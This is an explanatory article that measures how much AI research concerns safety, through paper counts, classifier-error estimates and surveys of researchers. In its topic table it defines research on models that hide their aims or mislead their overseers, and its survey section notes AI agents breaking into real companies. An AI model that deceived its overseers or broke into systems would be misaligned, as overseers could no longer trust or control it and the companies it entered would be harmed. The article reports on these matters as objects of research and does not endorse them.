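# Making AI safety the central debate among AI researchers

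## What would it mean for safety to be the central debate in AI research?

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It became a field in the mid-2010s, when a small number of researchers, philosophers and donors argued that future systems might escape human control and that the people building AI gave this too little attention. Advocates have since tried to move the subject from the margins of AI research to its center. They have written research agendas, funded research, signed public letters, and started conference tracks and journals. In a 2024 editorial, one journal's editors stated the aim as making safety "the central debate".

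Whether the advocates have succeeded depends a good deal on what "central" means, and on what counts as safety.

### Four meanings of "central"

- Safety could make up a large share of the papers that AI researchers publish. Anyone can check this by counting. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) is an early attempt at a neighbouring question: how often, over the years, AI researchers voiced ethical concerns in their flagship conferences and journals.
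- Researchers could rank safety high among the problems their field ought to work on, whatever they work on themselves. Surveys measure this.
- Safety could receive a large share of the field's money and computing power. Computing power matters separately because experiments on the largest models need great numbers of specialised chips, and a grant that covers salaries does not buy them.
- Safety research could change what companies build: which models they train, what they test before release, what they hold back.

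Different measures of how central safety is to AI research can give different results. A researcher can say in a survey that safety matters and then spend the year working on something else. A count of papers gives a two-person theory project the same weight as an experiment that occupied a data centre for a month.

Safety researchers may influence companies without producing a large share of papers, so a low count of safety papers would not by itself show that the advocates had failed. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field, credits the safety community's way of assessing catastrophic harm with shaping the safety frameworks of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These frameworks set out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In a 2024 ethnography of the safety community, Ahmed and colleagues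 found similar influence in government. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their finding as the "outsized policy sway of a relatively small group". Neither work measures the influence it describes, and a company can publish a framework without building anything differently.

People debate what they disagree about, so advocates could succeed in making safety the most debated subject in AI while most researchers still rejected their conclusions.

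### Narrow and wide definitions of safety

Counting the papers or money devoted to AI safety requires a definition of the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two. On the wide definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from building and using AI systems. On the narrow definition, their Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause, up to human extinction. They find that people often profess the wide definition but work by the narrow one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, as they quote it, opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, which are risks of extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

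A team that measures whether a language model treats women or Black people worse than others is doing safety research under the wide definition, but not, or only marginally, under the narrow one. Both definitions include a philosopher who asks whether a very capable AI agent would seek power whatever its final goal, on the grounds that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also discuss the Engineering Conception, on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards in a designed system, estimate how likely each one is and then manage the risk. This conception would exclude the philosopher, because an argument about the motives of hypothetical agents doesn't use those methods.

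So someone who switched from the narrow definition to the wide one could report a large increase in safety's share of AI research even if no researcher had changed what they do.

Much technical work is hard to classify under the two definitions. Interpretability research studies the computations inside existing models to explain their behaviour, and robustness research tests whether existing models hold up against inputs designed to make them fail. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such work counts under the narrow definition only on the assumption that lessons from present systems will carry over to future ones. Two teams could therefore run much the same experiments, and only the team that wrote about future systems in its introduction would have produced a safety paper. This means that a count of safety papers under the narrow definition partly measures how researchers describe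 their work.

The meaning of "AI safety" has also shifted over time. David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK government's AI institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the phrase around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by broadening it to include problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. This worked well enough that some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" to restore the narrower focus. He says "AI safety" is now again shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers more. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) instead says the field began with alignment (making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend) and the fear of existential risk, then broadened in response to critics to include governance and the safety of whole social and technical systems. Both accounts say the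 narrower concern came first. They may describe different years, and Krueger's is one participant's recollection.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments for the wide definition. First, it explains why the field's topics belong together, since large and small harms can have the same cause. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Second, a field should prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent than if it rules some out in advance. They respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would then lose their priority by saying that those risks would lose only their automatic priority, and that work on them would still come first if it had more merit.

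That reply is sound if funders and reviewers can compare the harm from a biased hiring tool, which they can measure, with the harm from a system nobody has built. If they can't, they will probably prioritize the measurable harm, whichever is larger. Defenders of the narrow definition fear this. Their disagreement with Harding and Kirk-Giannini is ultimately about how well institutions judge speculative risks, which a definition can't settle.

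Even the wide definition of safety excludes some questions about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini put questions of legitimate power largely outside it, such as whether a government has any right to let software decide who gets a benefit. They do the same with questions of justice, such as a victim's claim to redress, and with work on how AI could help people flourish. Wide safety therefore overlaps only partly with AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and other social effects of AI.

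### How AI research is published

A researcher's standing in AI depends more on conference papers than on journal articles, which matter most in most other sciences. The three main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, meet once a year and cover machine learning in general. Researchers submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, and a few others review it, usually without knowing who wrote it. Senior researchers then weigh the reviews, and the conference accepts or rejects the paper within months of submission. Most accepted authors present a poster, while a small fraction give a talk, which brings far more notice. Journals are slower and usually matter less for a young researcher looking for a job.

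Many papers reach their readers before peer review. Authors post them as preprints, most often on the website arXiv, and colleagues read, cite and build on them at once. A preprint can shape a field without passing review. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, with setting the field's early technical agenda, and they cite it as a preprint.

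Safety got its regular place at AI conferences in workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme held alongside the main programme, where review is lighter and a paper carries less prestige. As late as 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), the field had no independent conference, but safety workshops and panels had become a fixture at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, another large AI meeting. A good deal of safety work took place outside conferences. Safety researchers discuss technical ideas on a website called the AI Alignment Forum, and Ahmed and colleagues did their fieldwork on forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Someone who counted only conference papers would miss this activity, as would an AI researcher who read nothing else.

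The researchers work in university groups or company laboratories. A professor depends on grants and students and can publish what she likes. A company laboratory has far more computing power, and its managers decide which projects can use it and which results to publish. Researchers from the two often write papers together and move between jobs in each, but they answer to different funders.

### Three ideas from social science

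Conference organisers, editors and managers therefore all have some say over what AI researchers notice. Social scientists call this agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions a group discusses, as distinct from which answers it accepts. The idea comes from the study of elections. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and asked each to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they scored each issue by how much prominent coverage it received in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The voters' emphasis and the media's emphasis correlated at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

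McCombs and Shaw also tested a rival explanation, that voters notice mainly the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters who leaned towards a candidate agreed more closely with the news as a whole than with the news about their own party. McCombs and Shaw cautioned that correlation does not prove the media set the agenda. Their tables also cover only five main issues, and a correlation over so few points can be very high but imprecise. But they had a fair argument that the voters were not setting the agenda for the press. Five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four was based in Chapel Hill, so the town's voters could hardly have determined the coverage. They took their summary of the idea from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

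The argument about direction is weaker for AI research, because the readers are also the writers. If safety papers multiply at a conference, the organisers may have steered researchers towards the subject, or researchers may have turned to it on their own and sent in more papers. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) recounts how later studies of the media widened the idea from which issues are prominent to which aspects of an issue are prominent. Researchers could likewise focus on safety as a matter of offensive chatbots or of human extinction.

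Some questions never reach the agenda because scientists don't regard them as science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) calls it boundary-work when scientists describe science in a way that excludes a rival, often with authority, jobs or money at stake. One of his cases is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that the bumps on a skull reveal their size. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that the theory was too vague to test, that it served religious ambitions and that its leading advocate, George Combe, appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. Combe answered that experience alone should decide, and compared himself to Galileo. But Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the School of Arts closed its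 lecture halls to phrenologists, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely took up their questions.

The phrenologists were wrong about skulls, but some of their founder's ideas later became accepted science. Exclusion shows who held authority at the time, and both critics and defenders of AI safety could find support in the case. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* does boundary-work in AI when it says that calls to regulate AI often rest on confusing AI science with the hypotheses of science fiction. Safety researchers also draw boundaries, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini call it gatekeeping when they count a study as safety work only if its authors tie it to future catastrophe.

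People on the wrong side of such a line can organise. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, studied groups that pursue a research programme together despite resistance from their colleagues. For example, the founders of women's studies wanted universities to teach and study a subject that existing departments had neglected, and universities began to create degree programmes for it in the 1970s. Frickel and Gross propose that such a movement is more likely to arise when high-status people are unhappy with their field's main direction, and more likely to succeed when it has money, jobs and places to meet recruits, and when its members put their ideas in terms that resonate with the people they want to persuade.

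AI safety fits much of this. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* mentions the backing of Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, and the interest of philanthropic organisations. The conference workshops gave advocates a place to recruit. Krueger remembers the field's concerns broadening in 2015 from extinction to include car crashes, which is the kind of framing Frickel and Gross have in mind. The field's origins fit less well, because *Studying People to Study AI* traces them to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, neither of whom was a leading figure in machine learning.

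Some advocates knew the theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, published Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Frickel said that scientists are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. He also conceded that case studies, the usual method in this line of work, do not by themselves produce general knowledge. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on the philosophy of social science, argues that Frickel and Gross list conditions that help movements along but say little about how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes. Their theory can suggest where to look for the advocates' influence, in grants, meetings and choices of words, but it can't show that any one of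 these moved the field.

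## How much AI research is about safety?

In 2019 about one in 300 papers accepted at the three main AI conferences dealt with safety. In 2026 it was about one in twelve. Both figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had accepted since 2019. Other counts put safety's share of AI research from 2% to 20%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as safety and which papers they included in the total.

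### Safety papers at the three main conferences

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned every paper one of four labels based on its title and abstract. The "AI safety" label covered misalignment and risks from the most advanced models. A second label covered truthfulness, reliability and explainability, and a third covered ethics and fairness. Everything else went under general capabilities. A paper on biased hiring software would therefore be labelled as ethics, so this count is closer to the narrow definition of safety than to the wide one.

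| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS meets late in the year, so the 2026 total will rise. The share may not change much, because the three conferences have had similar shares so far.

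AI conferences have grown enormously, but the number of safety papers has grown much faster. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted the papers at five leading conferences, including the three main ones, and found 1,206 in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of accepted papers at the three main conferences rose a little over fourfold, while the number of safety papers rose 111-fold. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

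The largest relative increase came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers almost quadrupled. The commonly quoted 25-fold growth in share is uncertain because the 2019 figure is based on nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the growth was closer to 13-fold.

### What the safety papers study

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. The table shows the six largest topics and four small ones that are important to people worried about catastrophe.

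| Topic | What researchers do | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to follow its designers' or users' intentions | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do | 286 |
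| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers against misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Find ways for people to supervise work they can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims or mislead their overseers | 34 |
| Control | Design precautions that hold even if a model works against them | 9 |
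| Model organisms | Give a model a dangerous trait on purpose, in order to study it | 5 |

The six largest topics account for 89% of the safety papers. Scheming, control and model organisms bear most directly on the fear that a system might turn against its overseers, and they account for 48 papers in eight years, fewer than one in a thousand of all those accepted. That figure is probably too low, because the model could assign only one topic per paper, so an interpretability study of how to detect lying would count under interpretability. Even so, very little of the research at these conferences is about AI safety in the sense its founders meant. The model classified three papers under biological risk and two under the welfare of AI systems.

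Much of the growth is in work that companies and their customers would want regardless of their views on human extinction. A firm that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and to refuse requests for bomb recipes. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) makes this case for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a neural network has learned. It argues that as medicine, law and national security come to rely on large models, their users need to know why a model gave a particular answer, so demand for interpretability grows along with the models. The paper counted 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase, and suggested there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

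The evidence on which safety topics were largest is poor. In the conference classification, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. A separate count in *Whose Safety?* shows nearly the reverse, with interpretability and related work falling from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

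The conflict is partly due to small numbers. The conference classification found only 26 safety papers in 2020, and *Whose Safety?* marks any year with fewer than 50 as unstable. The two teams may also have disagreed about whether early work on fooling image classifiers counted as safety research. By 2025 there were enough papers for the shares to be steadier, but whether safety's share has risen or fallen since 2020 depends on whose labels one accepts.

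### Who writes them

The conference classification study then searched the full text of the safety papers for signs of a link to the organised safety community. It compiled a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, looked for those names in the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgments, and used a language model to check each match.

In 2019 they found a link to an organisation or funder on the list in 5 of the 9 safety papers. In 2026 they found one in 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve, or 16%. Nine papers are a weak baseline, but the rest of the data also show a decline. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 retrievable papers from the whole period had a link, which implies a share of around a third for the years before 2026. The organised community publishes more each year, but output from people outside it has grown faster. The 2026 total is 945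 papers higher than the 2019 total, and papers with no link account for about 800 of that increase.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical staff at dedicated safety organisations grew by about 21% a year. The number of safety papers at the three conferences roughly doubled each year between 2019 and 2025, too fast for those staff to have written most of the additional papers.

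Advocates could see this as their greatest success, since a movement that wants the whole field's attention needs outsiders to take up its questions. But the outsiders could also have never heard of the movement and just been working on newly popular chatbots. A funding acknowledgment can't show where a researcher got an idea. The search would miss a professor who turned to safety after reading a movement essay, and it would count a paper as linked if its author had accepted safety funding for work already under way.

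Rankings within the organised community depend on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited to the organisation that led it, the top three are MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers (48 papers); Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46); and Google DeepMind (42). The makers admit that their software gave Mila too much credit by including some papers that its members had only mentored or co-written. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, companies dominate, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers evidently co-write many papers that other people lead.

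Authors thanked Open Philanthropy far more often than any other philanthropic funder, in 120 papers compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's priorities therefore had a large influence on the part of the field that relies on donations, although 120 papers is only about 5% of all the safety papers counted.

These counts of links are all minimums. The search covered only the listed organisations, the first page of each paper and the opening of its acknowledgments, and the makers estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure from 16% to perhaps 17 or 18%. The makers conclude that funders should now try to improve the work of researchers already interested in safety, and worry less about attracting more of them.

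### Counts of the wider literature

The three main conferences publish a small and prestigious part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, covers journal articles, conference papers and preprints worldwide, as long as they are public and have an English title or abstract. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research.

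ETO's latest update, which covers 2019 to 2024, implies that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles by American researchers, 21% of the world's total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For AI as a whole, ETO counts 459,932 articles from China, or 25%, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide.

The change from 2% to 3% is not a reliable measure of one year's progress. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also reports better data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. Such changes can affect the counts considerably. The earlier edition attributed 30% of 45,000 safety articles, or about 13,500, to the United States. The new one attributes 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with the much busier 2024. The total should have risen, so the method must have changed.

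Comparisons within the latest edition are more reliable. Safety made up about 4.5% of American AI articles, 3.9% of German ones, 1.5% of Chinese ones and 1.2% of Indian ones. In all four countries, safety articles increased faster than AI articles overall. In China, for example, safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while all AI articles grew by 119%. The true Chinese share may be higher or lower, because the database omits many articles that appeared only in Chinese journals.

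ETO uses a much wider definition of safety than the conference classification and finds a larger share of safety papers over the same years. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's share is 3%, while the conference classification's is 1.9% (585 of 31,566 papers). The conference classification's 8.3% is higher than ETO's figure partly because it covers 2026 alone.

The gap between 1.9% and 3% is still surprisingly small for such different definitions. ETO counts research as AI safety if it aims to make systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability and ordinary robustness, such as whether a car's vision system works in snow. By this definition, the German car-parts maker Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

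The definition is broad, but it ordinarily omits policy research, most work on privacy, and research agendas. Omitting research agendas could well exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that helped found the field. *Whose Safety?* found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, so ETO's figure can't be used as a measure of safety and ethics research combined.

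The other reason for the small gap is that ETO counts a lot of applied work as AI research, which lowers safety's share. Its 1.84 million AI articles include nearly 200,000 on medicine, and the State Grid Corporation of China is among the companies that publish most. Articles on reading X-rays or forecasting electricity demand count as AI research, though few such articles would appear at NeurIPS.

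Safety makes up a larger share of the research when only generative AI papers are counted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. It classed 14% of academic papers (438 of 3,140) and 20% of company papers as safety and reliability research.

| Count | What counts as safety | Compared with | Years | Share |
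|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference classification | Misalignment and risks from advanced models | Papers at the three main conferences | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Conference classification | The same | Papers at ICLR and ICML | 2026 | 8.3% |
| ETO | Most work on making AI function as intended without side effects | AI articles in English, in all fields | 2019–2024 | about 3% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Safety and reliability | Academic papers on generative AI | January 2020–March 2025 | 14% |

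The conference figures seem the most useful for judging what AI researchers as a profession pay attention to, because the people who submit to NeurIPS are the ones advocates have been trying to persuade. The 14% figure describes a part of the field that safety researchers had good reason to join, since generative models gave them so much to study.

Searching for a phrase finds far fewer safety papers than any classifier does. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. About 198 of these date from 2024, while the conference classification found 370 safety papers that year at three conferences alone. Azmi and colleagues describe their 608 as the most cited publications, so the search may have matched more. But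 a phrase search still misses safety papers that don't use the phrase, and a paper on how to stop a chatbot from revealing bomb recipes can easily leave out the words "AI safety".

### How much classifier errors could matter

Nobody read all 55,794 conference papers, so the safety share depends on how often the language model was wrong. It can make two kinds of mistake, missing real safety papers and accepting papers on other subjects. Let *r*, the recall, be the fraction of real safety papers that it catches, and let *f*, the false-positive rate, be the fraction of all other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. If the true share is *t*, the observed share *o* is

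*o* = *r* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

and solving for the true share gives

*t* = (*o* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The write-up of the classification reports neither rate, so any correction has to assume them. Suppose the model caught 90% of safety papers and wrongly labelled 2% of the rest as safety. For 2026 the true share would be (8.34 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 7.2%. The 2026 conferences accepted some 11,100 papers on other subjects, so the 2% error would account for 222 papers, more than a fifth of the 999 labelled as safety.

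The 2019 result gives an upper limit for *f* in that year. The model labelled only nine papers, or 0.33%, as safety. Even if all nine labels were wrong, the false-positive rate was only about 0.33%. If that rate stayed constant, the true share for 2026 would be (8.34 − 0.33) / (90 − 0.33), or about 8.9%. This is higher than the observed 8.34% because the model would have missed more safety papers than it wrongly accepted.

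But there is good reason to doubt that the rate stayed constant. In 2019 most machine learning papers looked nothing like safety papers, so a model would rarely have mislabeled a paper on a new image classifier as work on misalignment. By 2026 much of the field worked on language models and used the same vocabulary as safety researchers. "Alignment", for example, can mean preventing a system from deceiving people or just making its answers more helpful. Papers on false statements by chatbots are also close to the border, which the classification's creators concede is fuzzy.

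A classifier's false-positive rate can vary a lot with the papers it is tested on, as it does for ETO's classifier. ETO's *Documentation* reports a precision of 73.1%, meaning that 73.1% of the articles the classifier labelled as safety really were, and a recall of 79.8%, meaning that it found 79.8% of the safety articles. Together with the classifier's overall score, these figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the others. Its false-positive rate must be lower across AI research as a whole, because it labels only about 3% of all AI articles as safety. The rate was probably higher in the test because ETO drew many of the test articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, where articles on other subjects are unusually hard to tell apart from safety articles. The three main conferences have probably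 become more like those venues since 2019.

Recall may also have changed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the literature since 2016, found that much safety research concerned safe reinforcement learning, which aims to prevent a system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. A model used to identify papers on misalignment and frontier risks might label such papers as reliability research. If so, it missed more safety papers in the early years than in later ones, and the apparent growth is too large.

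Combining these doubts gives a rough lower estimate of the growth. If the model caught only 45% of safety papers in 2019, the true share that year was about 0.74%. If *f* had reached 2% by 2026, the true share that year was about 7.2%. The growth would then be nearly tenfold, which is far less than 25-fold but still large. Errors could explain the whole 2026 figure only if the model mislabelled about one in twelve papers on other subjects, which seems implausible given that it labelled almost nothing as safety in 2019.

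Checking papers by hand would narrow the range. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* also used language models to classify papers, and tested the models against papers that people had labelled. Running the same test on a thousand or so conference papers from each of several years would give a separate false-positive rate for each year. Some uncertainty would remain, because the "true share" in the formula depends partly on who labels the papers. When ETO had two people independently judge 256 articles, they agreed on only 75%.

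### Research that paper counts miss

The conference classification includes only papers that passed review for the main programme, so it misses workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, where its makers acknowledge that a large part of safety research appears. For instance, it counts nine papers on control, but proponents of control may publish elsewhere. The makers recommend using their figures to measure how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. That is the question here, so the omission matters less than it would in a survey of the safety field.

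ETO includes preprints, but neither source covers research that companies keep to themselves. Before releasing a model, a company may test it for dangerous abilities, fix what it finds, and publish a summary alongside the model or nothing at all. Such work can affect the public more than most conference papers do, but the totals include none of it. Companies also withhold other research, including methods for making models more capable. Without knowing how much of each they withhold, we can't tell whether safety's share of published papers is higher or lower than its share of all AI research.

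A count of papers also doesn't show whether they are good or would help in a catastrophe. The researchers who classified the conference papers considered scoring each one for its relevance to existential risk, but gave up the idea because they found that language models judged this badly and human judgments sometimes contradicted each other.

Citations are the usual proxy for influence, and safety articles average more of them than AI articles as a whole. In its 2018–2023 edition, ETO found 28 citations per safety article and 16 per AI article. But the AI average is lowered by a lot of applied work that few people cite. Among companies that do a lot of basic AI research, safety's advantage is much less consistent. In the 2019–2024 tables, Microsoft's safety articles average about 100 citations and its AI articles 105. Meta's average 71 and 112, while Amazon's average 59 and 45. Citation totals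 also don't distinguish between a safety paper that changed how other AI researchers work and one that only safety researchers cite.

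## What do AI researchers think of the risks and of safety research?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want more safety research, and about half of them think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. But most researchers don't answer surveys, and far fewer do safety research than say they want more of it.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news outlet, covered them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the three main conferences, at two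 broader AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

Most of these researchers (72%) wanted more or much more AI safety research. AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of this question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

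The respondents were split on how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. AI Impacts reported that 68% of respondents to the previous survey, in 2023, thought AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

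Their most common worries also differed from the fears that started the safety field. In the fourth survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. So the 72% who want more safety research can't all have the narrow definition of safety in mind, and many would presumably welcome more work on deepfakes.

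### What other surveys found

*Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports the results of a survey that researchers at University College London (UCL) ran in summer 2024. More than 4,000 AI researchers replied. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Their top concerns were misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). Portfolio notes that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they mostly are not.

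The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance when asked about it and still think of misinformation first. But the open-ended question is closer to how McCombs and Shaw measured the voters' agenda, and by that measure extinction was far from being AI researchers' central concern in 2024.

A presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% were academics and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder. In a forum post, van der Weij quotes the report as finding that, when made to choose, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The other 23% put AGI first.

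That is weak evidence of support for safety research, because few people would say they prefer an unacceptable level of risk. Also, 76% of the respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so most of them gave up little by ranking AGI second.

The newest and smallest poll is by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The share wanting to slow development is higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace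 in December 2024, but this may not mean that opinion has shifted, because the questions differed and a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

### Support for safety research since 2016

AI Impacts has asked in every survey whether society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. In 2016, 47% of respondents said it should, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The figure was about 70% in both 2022 and 2023, and 72% in 2024.

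Most of the rise came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate survey of machine learning researchers, had already found that 68% wanted safety to have more priority. Its definition of safety may have raised that figure, since few engineers would object to making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. But AI Impacts got nearly the same result in 2022 with its own question.

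Researchers' support for safety research grew mostly before they began to expect powerful AI much sooner, so the change in expectations doesn't explain most of the growth. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and reports the year by which respondents collectively think this is 50% likely. That year moved only from 2061 to 2059 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, while support for safety research rose by more than 20 points. The forecast then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, while support rose by two or three points.

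The lack of change since 2022 is harder to interpret, because the question is about having more safety research than there is now. Safety's share of papers at the three main conferences more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. If researchers had a fixed amount of safety research in mind, the share wanting more should have fallen. Perhaps their idea of the right amount grew as AI became more capable. Or perhaps many of them didn't know how much safety research there was, and meant only that safety is important.

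### How wording changes the answers

The surveys' best-known result, the probability of extinction, depends heavily on how AI Impacts asks the question. In 2023 every respondent estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Each also received one of three more specific questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording of these questions and the range of the results.

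| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% |
| The chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that they do so within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

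The second and last answers can't both be right. Any catastrophe caused by our inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. No individual made this mistake, since each person saw only one of the three specific questions. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording.

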